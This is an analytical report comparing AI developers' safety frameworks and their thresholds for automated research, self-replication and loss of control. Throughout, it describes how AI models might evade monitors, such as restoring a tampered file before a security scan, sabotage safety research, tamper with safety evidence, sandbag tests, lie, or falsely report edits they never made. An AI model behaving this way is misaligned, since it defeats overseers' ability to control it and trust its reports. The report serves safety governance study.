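The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself matters most for the security of model weights. Anthropic recommends that any developer at the AI research threshold make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal or modify its models and cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security at about RAND level 4. Its own plan is to complete "moonshot" research projects into how to achieve unprecedented security against such attackers. Anthropic could therefore fulfil its plan by finishing the research, even if it still could not stop these attackers.

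Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system for internal use, which will keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with the published principles for Anthropic's models. If a research agent started an unauthorised training run, for example, the records should show who or what started it. Anthropic also plans to test its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings.

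Under the industry recommendations, which go further, a developer should argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would require controls on the chief executive as well as on engineers. The developer should also argue strongly that its models have no dangerous goals or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the safety assessment, so the developer would have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence.

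Anthropic sets dates and details for much of this work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals the company calls ambitious but not binding. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's restrictions) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who are rewarded for finding them. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after testing the method on the filters that block help with biological weapons. This is useful progress against misuse, but it does little to control research agents inside the company.

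Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover models that it uses only internally if it uses them for large-scale, fully autonomous research or has found that they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It can start using the model before publishing, so a fast research system could do a month of work before the analysis appears.

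### When an outside review becomes mandatory

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right.

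The reviewer receives a nearly unredacted copy of the report and has about 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning and the redactions. Reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The Trust can also request a review when the two conditions that trigger one do not apply.

The November announcement makes the first condition harder to interpret. Anthropic met the threshold based on models it has yet to build, while the review rule depends on whether a model covered by the report has done so. If Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold, it could argue that a report covering only current models does not need an outside review. That would be strange, because the purpose of counting expected acceleration is to act before it arrives. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating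 the implications" of the determination and had promised further reports. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027.

METR has already done something close to such a review voluntarily. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the announcement, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that progress was running at 1.97 times the normal rate. The public version gave the rate only as less than double the normal one. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

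Both "less than double" and 1.97 are accurate, but only 1.97 shows how close the company was, which is a good argument for outside review. However, METR was not free to publish all the evidence it could see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study released the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

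### What Anthropic promises if it is in the lead

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

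In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Many cases fit neither of these two situations. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to reach the threshold, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has poor ones. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. This follows from the collective-action argument, but it means that a single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to delay.

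The promise about being in the lead is also unlikely to apply soon. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading American companies were "rarely more than a few months apart". It would be hard to hold that view and also have clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model.

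A third commitment applies more widely but requires less. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but does not commit to a delay. The company says it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

### Objections to the new policy

Williams and Freund initially reacted badly to the rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They argue that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas the reaction would be weaker if Anthropic admitted high risk in a Risk Report and justified deployment anyway. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else.

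Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and that the escape clause would have allowed it to continue. Using the clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even if this was untrue. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it will not honour. Even so, some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood the commitment as binding and the company had not corrected them. Williams and Freund accept that complaint, although they largely agree with the reasons for the change.

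They also fear that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting anything like the Risk Reports. They criticise how much still depends on Anthropic's account of itself, since it sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval to deploy models above a certain level. Neither step would have been a great burden or depended on what rivals did.

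They also object that a company that sees regulation as the solution should campaign harder for it. Anthropic has since done more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the overall pace of AI. This partly answers the objection but restores none of the duties Anthropic removed from its own policy.

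The November announcement gives some support to both sides. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because onerous consequences gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Under version 2.2, a declaration of dramatic acceleration would have called for security against state-level attackers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic declared that it had met a similar threshold while still uncertain about its newest model, which is the candour the rewrite was meant to encourage. But critics can reply that the declaration was easy to make because so little followed from it.

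### The 14-day wait

Anthropic has slowed down in ways that its policy does not require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also postponed the full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones.

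The closest thing to a consequence of crossing the AI research threshold is a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, but he described the shorter wait as an experiment that the company might extend. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

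In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei had recommended would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months.

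Even 84 days probably overestimates the slowdown. Researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. The wait would be more useful if Anthropic used it to test the new model and could extend it when the results were bad. The wait is also not yet part of the policy. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after the announcement, it still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

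### What OpenAI must do at High and Critical

OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard for any model that reaches High in AI self-improvement. It lists no other safeguard specific to that threshold. It requires the same controls for models that reach High in biology or cybersecurity, so if a model has already reached High in either area, reaching it in AI self-improvement adds no further requirement.

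OpenAI requires more at High in cybersecurity than at High in self-improvement, adding protection against misuse before release and protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. The second requirement would make just as much sense for self-improvement, because a model at High in that category helps every researcher in the company and so has many opportunities to interfere with their work. OpenAI suggests a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response when a model can act alone for long periods and has reached High in any Tracked Category. A research agent might need such a report, but crossing the self-improvement threshold alone does not guarantee one.

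OpenAI requires little at the High threshold because it is mainly a warning to prepare for Critical, the threshold for fully automated research. But OpenAI does not say how to measure that preparation and does not require a public account of it.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It had specified neither for self-improvement when it published the framework. This is the clearest duty to stop in any current framework, and it applies even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. But OpenAI could read "specified" as allowing development to resume once it has written the standard. The framework's general rule is stricter and requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

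OpenAI has already applied the equivalent rule for cybersecurity, which is worded almost identically. On 1 September 2026, it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and described the safeguards it would use. It released the model two days later. Constantin had reported in August that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, so meeting the standard did cost money. But the case suggests that OpenAI treats Critical more as a demand for stronger safeguards, which it can prepare before the formal designation, than as a reason for a long pause.

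A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that, even before a model reaches any threshold, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The documents would cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI was still working on a framework. If the framework became binding, it would cover the period between High and Critical, where the company currently has few specific duties.

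OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and say publicly that it is relaxing them, and it must remain more protective than the other developer.

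That last condition gives OpenAI a minimum standard that Anthropic's old escape clause lacked, although the minimum falls if the rival is very careless. OpenAI's clause is also hard to apply to AI research, because a rival that has automated its research may keep the system to itself, leaving OpenAI with little evidence about the system's abilities or safeguards.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic

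Google DeepMind addresses internal use most directly. In September 2025, it extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its AI research levels. A safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that the developer has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Previously, the company had promised these reviews only for external launches. The change covers the period when a research model is likely to be used most, although Google DeepMind gives no figure for "large-scale".

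Google DeepMind presents its RAND security levels for model weights as recommendations for the whole field, and argues that one company's security is much less valuable if others do not match it. Anthropic gave similar reasoning a year later, in 2026. If existing safeguards are not enough, Google DeepMind's response may include pausing deployment or development, but it does not promise to do so.

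Microsoft's promise to stop is firmer. If it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, it will pause development and deployment until its safeguards are adequate. This applies to every risk in its framework, including AI research, which falls under the category of advanced autonomy. A model rated High also needs tighter control over who can access its weights and further review before deployment. However, Microsoft itself decides whether a risk has been sufficiently reduced, so the pause depends on its own judgement.

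Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds its threshold without appropriate safeguards, and to protect such a model with stronger security. The threshold is full automation of AI research, and a system that capable could start causing harm inside the company. The deployment rule therefore addresses the risk poorly, unless Amazon counts its own researchers' use of the model as deployment.

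Magic would halt development if its models passed a set score on general coding tests before it had prepared its tests for dangerous abilities. If those tests revealed a serious danger, it could, in the worst case, delay or pause development until it had contained the problem. The first rule is unusually easy to check because it depends on a benchmark score and whether the tests exist.

### Four minimum safeguards

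Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, proposed four safeguards for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI research:

- Understanding: people at the company thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, even when AI does the work.
- Detection: the company can tell when its own AI agents seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
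- Disclosure: the company quickly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.
- Security: once rapid self-improvement to catastrophic abilities becomes possible, the company can stop people and AI systems, inside or outside, from stealing its critical software.

No company attaches all four to its AI research threshold. Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan is the closest match for detection. It also helps with understanding, but a complete record doesn't ensure that a person understands it, especially if AI does the reading. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its November filing that it might "lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude took over more of its work. OpenAI requires monitoring of misaligned models through its cybersecurity category, but its High threshold for self-improvement adds no requirements for detection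 or understanding.

Disclosure is the weakest of the four. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model that reaches one of its capability levels poses a serious, unmitigated risk. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and some analyses of individual models, which officials can read, but it allows itself weeks or months to do so. If automated research can compress a year of progress into a few months, as the companies fear, a report published 30 days later may describe models that are already out of date.

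The security measures closest to the proposal are Google DeepMind's level 4 recommendation and Anthropic's old AI R&D-5 standard, which both describe protection against state-level attackers. Anthropic now only recommends its standard, and Google DeepMind has never unconditionally promised to meet level 4.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern that process. They found a similar weakness in the duty to halt. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another. But almost none had specified the capability level at which they would pause development, so there was little good practice to copy on this point.

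The study appeared in December 2025, so Anthropic earned its top score under its old policy, which included the affirmative case and the duty to pause training. The rewritten policy would probably do better on transparency and worse on pausing. The scores also cover all kinds of risk, so a high total does not mean a company has strong duties at its AI research threshold. OpenAI's halt at Critical and Magic's rule about unfinished tests are more specific than most. But OpenAI's halt applies only once a model can automate research completely, and Magic's rule concerns whether the company is ready to test its models.

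## Thresholds for loss of control instead of autonomy

Some developers have a separate risk category for models acting against their makers, called loss of control or misalignment. xAI and Naver use this category instead of replication and AI research thresholds, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it alongside their AI research thresholds.

A developer can base a loss-of-control threshold on either capability or propensity. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do when it tries, for example whether it can switch off the logging on the server it runs on. A propensity threshold depends on what the model tends to do, for example how often, without being told to, it switches off the logging because the logs are slowing down its work.

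Evaluators measure a model's ability by pushing it to do its best, but to measure its propensity they have to watch it do what looks like ordinary work, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. AISI has built simulations of an AI company's internal work for this purpose, and has used them to test whether pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research.

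### xAI's honesty test

In the first draft of its framework, from February 2025, xAI (2025) named malicious use and loss of control as the two major categories of risk. It promised an update within three months but took six. The *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August (xAI, 2025) added the condition that a model must have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" to be released.

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a benchmark designed to separate lying from being wrong. It first asks a model a neutral question to establish what the model believes, then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, and compares the two answers. For example, a model that has read a safety report on a phone might answer, when asked neutrally, that the battery overheats. If it then plays the manufacturer's sales assistant and tells a customer that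 the battery is fine, it has lied. A model that says the battery is fine both times because it wrongly believes so has only made a mistake. Dodging the question doesn't count as a lie either.

A model could lie in response to 499 of 1,000 questions and still meet xAI's condition. In the same framework, xAI set a much stricter limit for weapons, requiring models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

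xAI's reasoning was that nobody can specify loss-of-control scenarios precisely, but that a tendency to deceive or flatter people could make many of them more likely. Deception would indeed help a model that wanted to escape oversight. The rule also had a number in it, which is more than most companies offer, and outsiders could run the benchmark themselves.

### What a pass shows about autonomy

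A pass on MASK gives almost no information about whether a model could replicate itself or automate research, because the benchmark tests neither skill. A model can be honest or dishonest whether it is weak or capable of running a whole laboratory. Even an honest model could rent servers and manage copies of itself for a criminal, if it were willing to obey.

Even as a measure of propensity, MASK covers a narrow part of the problem. The pressure to lie comes from the prompt, so a model that lies may just be following instructions. Loss of control is more about what a model does when it has its own reason to mislead its developer, for example to hide that it copied a file it should not have touched. A MASK score doesn't show whether a model would do this. xAI acknowledged part of the difficulty by warning that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test.

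The AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes the point more harshly, arguing that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". xAI had not replied a week after the post first appeared on LessWrong.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also pointed out that xAI had already released a model that did not meet the rule. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI said this did not raise serious concerns because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and few people would use it as a general assistant. The critique replied that the rule made no exception for weaker models or particular uses, and it questioned how any account of loss of control could leave out coding agents. Coding agents run commands and edit files, often with little supervision, so they have more opportunity than a chatbot to do something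 their developer would not want.

xAI's excuse about weaker capabilities is more reasonable than the one about coding, and it undermines the rule. If a dishonest model is safe because it can't do much, then the company needs to know how much a model can do before it can interpret an honesty score. xAI could have added a capability threshold to the condition. Instead, xAI (2025) repeated the MASK condition unchanged in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that December.

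### xAI's framework under SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). The business has since changed its trading name to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceXSI, the name in its *Terms of Service* (2026), but its first framework under SpaceX, effective from 30 June 2026, still uses the name xAI.

In that framework, xAI (2026) keeps loss of control as one of four main risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It drops the MASK condition and now plans to use behavioural tests, simulated deployments in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) and monitoring after release. xAI promises to develop or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It mentions risk tiers for each category but does not publish them.

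The sandbox trials should be a better guide to loss of control than MASK was, because they let evaluators watch what an agent does as well as what it says. The promise also covers development, which the old release condition did not. But outsiders can no longer check whether the condition is met, because it now depends on whether the company finds a risk acceptable rather than on whether a model lied on fewer than half of the questions.

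xAI does not explain in the new framework why it has no AI research threshold. In both of its later 2025 frameworks, it mentioned automated research only as something it might measure and publish, for instance as the share of its code that its models write. It gives more of a reason for leaving out replication. It regards stories of a superintelligent system escaping as "speculative", and notes that many of them assume hacking skills, such as the ability to copy itself secretly across servers, which it already tracks under cyberattacks.

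This argument that other thresholds already cover replication again overlooks a model that funds itself through fraud. In addition, xAI's safeguards against cyberattacks consist largely of training models to refuse harmful requests and filtering user input. These measures are designed for malicious users and would do little about a model that began copying itself without being asked.

The company's recent model cards show how far honesty and capability can diverge. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still had a section on loss of control. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, five days after the model's public launch, instead reports honesty under "Behaviors" and treats it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Grok 4.5 lied on 0.67% of questions in a regraded version of MASK that ignores answers in which the model is obviously playing a role.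 Ignoring these answers is reasonable in principle, since an actor who plays a liar is not lying. But many situations that pressure a model also give it a role, like the sales assistant, so the score depends heavily on what the grader considers obvious. The score can't be compared with the 71.9% from the year before.

Another test in the same card is more relevant to honesty in agents. It checks whether a model claims to have made edits or run commands when it hasn't. Only 84% of Grok 4.5's reports were completely true. Some of its false claims may have been mistakes, and the two rival models in the comparison did worse, but the remaining 16% is still far above the earlier 0.67%.

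Meanwhile, the models were getting better at AI research. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9% and describes tests of how well the model can automate parts of building its successors. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, the highest of seven models, on 29 tasks from the daily work of the company's engineers, such as debugging training systems and finding out how a model had cheated in training.

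An earlier version of Grok 4.6 also spent five hours trying to speed up the software that runs it. It tried 297 ideas and proposed seven changes, three of which xAI adopted. Together they let the system read prompts 3.1% faster and write answers 1.5% faster. These gains are small and far from automating research. But xAI presents better tools for training and testing models as a goal because they should speed up progress elsewhere. Much the same feedback loop led other companies to set a threshold. xAI uses high scores to promote its models and does not say that they would affect its safeguards.

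SpaceX kept the same emphasis when it released Grok 4.7 in September. Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the company highlighted safeguards against harmful requests in biology and cybersecurity. It also designed the model to work with software that splits complex jobs among several agents, which makes the behaviour of unsupervised agents more important.

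### Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels

Google DeepMind also has a category for models that undermine human control, but it sets capability thresholds for that category. It introduced two illustrative levels of "instrumental reasoning" in February 2025, in the same revision that removed its replication level. Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would help achieve a goal, including hiding the goal from people who would object.

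The levels depend on a model's situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to work out its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test and who reads its logs. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. While fixing a billing program, a model with both abilities might notice that a security scan runs every night and, just before the scan, restore a file it had tampered with.

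A model reaches the first level when both abilities are strong enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The proposed safeguard is an automated monitor that looks for such scheming, for example in the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A model reaches the second level when the company can't rule out the danger even with the monitor in place.

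Google DeepMind calls its approach exploratory, which is fair because the company had a safeguard for the first level but only a plan for more research at the second. The first safeguard also depends on a model needing to write down its dangerous reasoning, and OpenAI's sandbagging tests on GPT-6 Astra suggest that models may stop needing to do so.

Both levels concern a model's ability to undermine control, not whether it wants to. A model without the ability is safe in this respect whatever its goals are, and arguing this is simpler than proving that its goals are good. The argument fails once models have the ability, and the company then needs either effective monitoring or evidence about the models' propensity to undermine control.

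### Naver's quarterly assessments

The South Korean internet company Naver divides its AI Safety Framework of June 2024 into loss of control and misuse. It describes loss of control as AI systems severely disempowering humanity.

Naver planned to assess its most capable systems for this risk every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It proposed using computing power as an indicator of performance because larger models are usually more capable.

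This schedule sets when Naver tests for danger but doesn't define what result would count as dangerous. METR therefore did not include Naver among the nine companies it credited with capability thresholds in December 2025, although it did credit Naver with conditions for holding back a release. The schedule is still somewhat useful because regular dates make testing harder to put off. But computing power is an increasingly poor guide to capability, because better training methods and tools can make a model much more capable without a larger training run.

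### Anthropic's threshold for trusted systems

Anthropic's threshold combines a model's capability with how people use it. Since version 3.0, the table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy has included a row for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. In the current version, the row covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It applies only if these conditions together make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

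Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A model that answers customers' questions about train times would therefore be below the threshold, while an identical model that writes the code for the next training run might be above it. The threshold might later apply to governments.

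The threshold does not require any sign of bad intentions. Propensity becomes relevant afterwards, when a developer argues that its systems will not commit such sabotage, as Anthropic recommends every developer do. At first, the argument may rest mostly on what the models can't do. As they improve, it would need some mixture of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests showing that a model can't commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people.

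Anthropic plans to use its Risk Reports to describe its models' abilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It expects to keep meeting its own recommendation but does not guarantee this, because future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### Would these lines catch a capable model?

The table gives the most likely answer for a model that could replicate and for one that could automate AI research.

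| Line | Model able to replicate | Model able to automate research |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, MASK condition (2025) | No | No |
| xAI, current framework | Only if hacking tests or sandbox trials reveal it | No |
| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning | Only if it can also evade oversight | Only if it can also evade oversight |
| Naver | Unknown, since no result counts as a trigger | Unknown, for the same reason |
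| Anthropic, high-stakes settings | Only if it also has trusted access | Probably, once the company relies on it |

Google DeepMind's loss-of-control levels would cover some self-replicating models, because a copy that has to hide from administrators needs stealth. They could miss a model that rents servers openly under a false company name. Google DeepMind's separate AI research levels would still cover a model that is very good at research but not deceptive.

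Anthropic's row requires only moderate autonomy, so it could take effect well before the company's AI research threshold. Claude already leads a sizeable share of the company's research, so it would be hard to argue that the company does not rely on Claude. The row is useful for replication mainly while a model is still inside the company. A model that copied its own weights out of the company might well be committing the kind of sabotage Anthropic has in mind. The row would not apply to a stolen model that criminals were using, because nobody would be trusting it with anything sensitive.

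### The argument for measuring danger more directly

Supporters of loss-of-control thresholds can argue that replication and research ability are only indirect signs of danger. A company may want a model that does excellent research, but it fears one that also secretly corrupts the results. The risk depends on both how often a model attempts something harmful and how often it succeeds.

Suppose two models each carry out a million tasks. The first attempts sabotage once in a million tasks and succeeds half the time, so the company should expect 0.5 successful acts. The second attempts it once in a thousand tasks but succeeds only 5% of the time, so the company should expect 50. A capability threshold would rank the first model as more dangerous, although the second would be expected to commit a hundred times as many successful acts of sabotage.

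A rate that low is hard to measure. If a developer runs 10,000 simulated tasks and sees no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million real tasks would include about 300 sabotage attempts. Even this estimate assumes that the simulations resemble real work and that the model doesn't recognise them. A model may also underperform on capability tests on purpose, but those tests don't require the developer to catch a rare event.

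A model's propensity to misbehave can also change after testing. Someone who steals a well-behaved model's weights can retrain it to behave badly, which is much easier than teaching it to do AI research. Some harms of automated research can occur even when the model is obedient, so good behaviour does not protect against them.

Anthropic's approach suggests how a developer could use both kinds of evidence. Ability and access determine when the developer has to make a case for safety, and evidence about propensity can then form part of that case. A developer that finds its model well behaved would still have to explain why it trusts the finding, whereas xAI's old rule required only a score below 50%.

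## Signatories that set neither threshold, and their reasons

In December 2025, four signatories of the Seoul commitments had safety frameworks without a threshold for autonomous replication, AI research or loss of control: Meta, G42, Cohere and Nvidia. Eight more had no framework for severe risks. Meta matters most here because it builds large general-purpose models and explained its choice at length. In April 2026 it partly reversed that choice by adding loss of control to its framework, with tests of AI research ability, but it still has no replication threshold.

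### Meta's method: start from the catastrophe

Most developers start with a dangerous capability and decide which safeguards it requires. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), Meta started with the disasters it wanted to prevent. It traced the chains of events that could cause each one and described the essential steps in which somebody would use an AI model, which it called "threat scenarios". For each scenario, it identified the skills a model would need, called "enabling capabilities", and tested for them.

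One of the disasters is a fully automated break-in at a large company that has patched its software and follows good security practice. An attacker uses a model to enter the network, find valuable data, and steal it or hold it to ransom, for much less than the black-market price. One enabling capability is solving difficult hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional. Meta would keep training a model that lacked the necessary skills and monitor how they developed. If a model had them, Meta would test whether it could carry out the scenario.

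Meta rated a model by how much it added to what an attacker could already do. A model that gave no significant help was rated Moderate, and Meta could release it. A model that gave significant help was rated High, and Meta would hold it back until safeguards reduced the risk. A model was rated Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would then stop developing it.

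Meta listed three disasters in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. It considered these the most urgent and said its method kept it from spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks from particular capabilities that may not plausibly be presented by the technology" it was building. It did not say which risks it meant, so readers have to infer that autonomous replication and automated research were among them.

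Meta also required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI adopted almost the same four criteria two months later and added that a risk must be measurable. OpenAI decided that AI self-improvement met its criteria and replication did not, whereas Meta included neither, so applying the criteria takes a lot of judgement.

The method also made some risks hard to find, because Meta defined threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" could use AI to cause a catastrophe. No threat actor is involved when a model spreads on its own, or when a company automates its research and loses track of what its models are doing.

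### Automated research as an enabling capability

Meta did mention automated AI research in its instructions for preparing a model for testing. Testers were supposed to give the model the tools an attacker might add, and to account for enabling capabilities "such as automated AI R&D" that could make the model easier to improve.

Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of a set of questions about laboratory problems, too few to be much use to someone making a biological weapon. If it is also good enough at AI research to collect training data and retrain a copy of itself, the copy might correctly answer 80%. The first score would then understate the danger. This matters especially for a company that publishes its models' weights, as Meta intended to keep doing, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model.

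Meta's approach treats a model's AI research ability as something that multiplies the risk from weapons and hacking. This is a sensible precaution against misuse and offers more protection than ignoring AI research would, but it attaches no safeguards to research ability itself. If Meta had built a model that doubled the pace of the company's research but could not be made much more dangerous in biology or hacking, the model's rating would have stayed the same. The approach also focuses on what an attacker could do with the model, although Meta has far more computing power for research than most attackers do.

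Meta's 2025 framework came closer to covering one part of replication, earning money. Its third cybersecurity disaster was widespread economic damage from automated fraud, including long scams that build up a victim's trust before taking their savings. The model would also have to move the money and keep its accounts and websites from being shut down. A model that supported itself through fraud would need many of these skills. Meta's tests could therefore have detected part of a risk that OpenAI's definition of replication handles badly, although they did not cover whether the model could rent servers or keep copies of itself running.

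### The trouble with "uniquely"

*Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, objected that nobody could tell how to interpret "uniquely". Meta's definition suggests that its model would not count if a rival's model or a few human experts could also carry out the attack, because it requires that the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Two companies that released equally dangerous models in the same week could each cite the other's model as the reason its own did not count. The definition would have been particularly weak for AI research, since the leading developers are often only a few months apart.

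The group also complained that a model had to possess every enabling capability for a scenario, so one that helped with only one important step could be left without safeguards. This is a fair description of how a model reaches Critical, but it is less fair to the framework as a whole, because a model could be rated High for giving significant help even if it could not carry out any scenario.

Meta's "net new" test had a similar weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that Meta compared a model with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. The Forum warns that such comparisons can lead to "risk creep", in which each model adds a little to the danger but none adds enough to cross a threshold. If five models in a row each make an attack 10% more likely than the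 one before, the attack ends up 61% more likely (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document on 7 April 2026, fixes much of this. Its main standard is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning only that the model is a material factor. Meta also changed the "net new" test to compare what people could do with the model against what they could do without any general-purpose AI, so a rival's dangerous release no longer makes Meta's model look safer.

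| Rating | Test in 2025 | Response in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop only if catastrophic risks are acceptable |
| High | Gives significant help towards a scenario | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only with safeguards that Meta has validated |
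| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | Gives no significant help | Release | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy |

The new responses differ less from the old ones in practice than their weaker wording suggests. The largest change in wording is from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations", but the 2025 framework also allowed Meta to resume development or release a model once it had adequate safeguards. The lower bar for a High rating should also bring more models under the rules.

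The largest addition is loss of control. Meta explained in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), that as models advance it needs to evaluate how they behave "when given greater autonomy" and whether the controls on them work.

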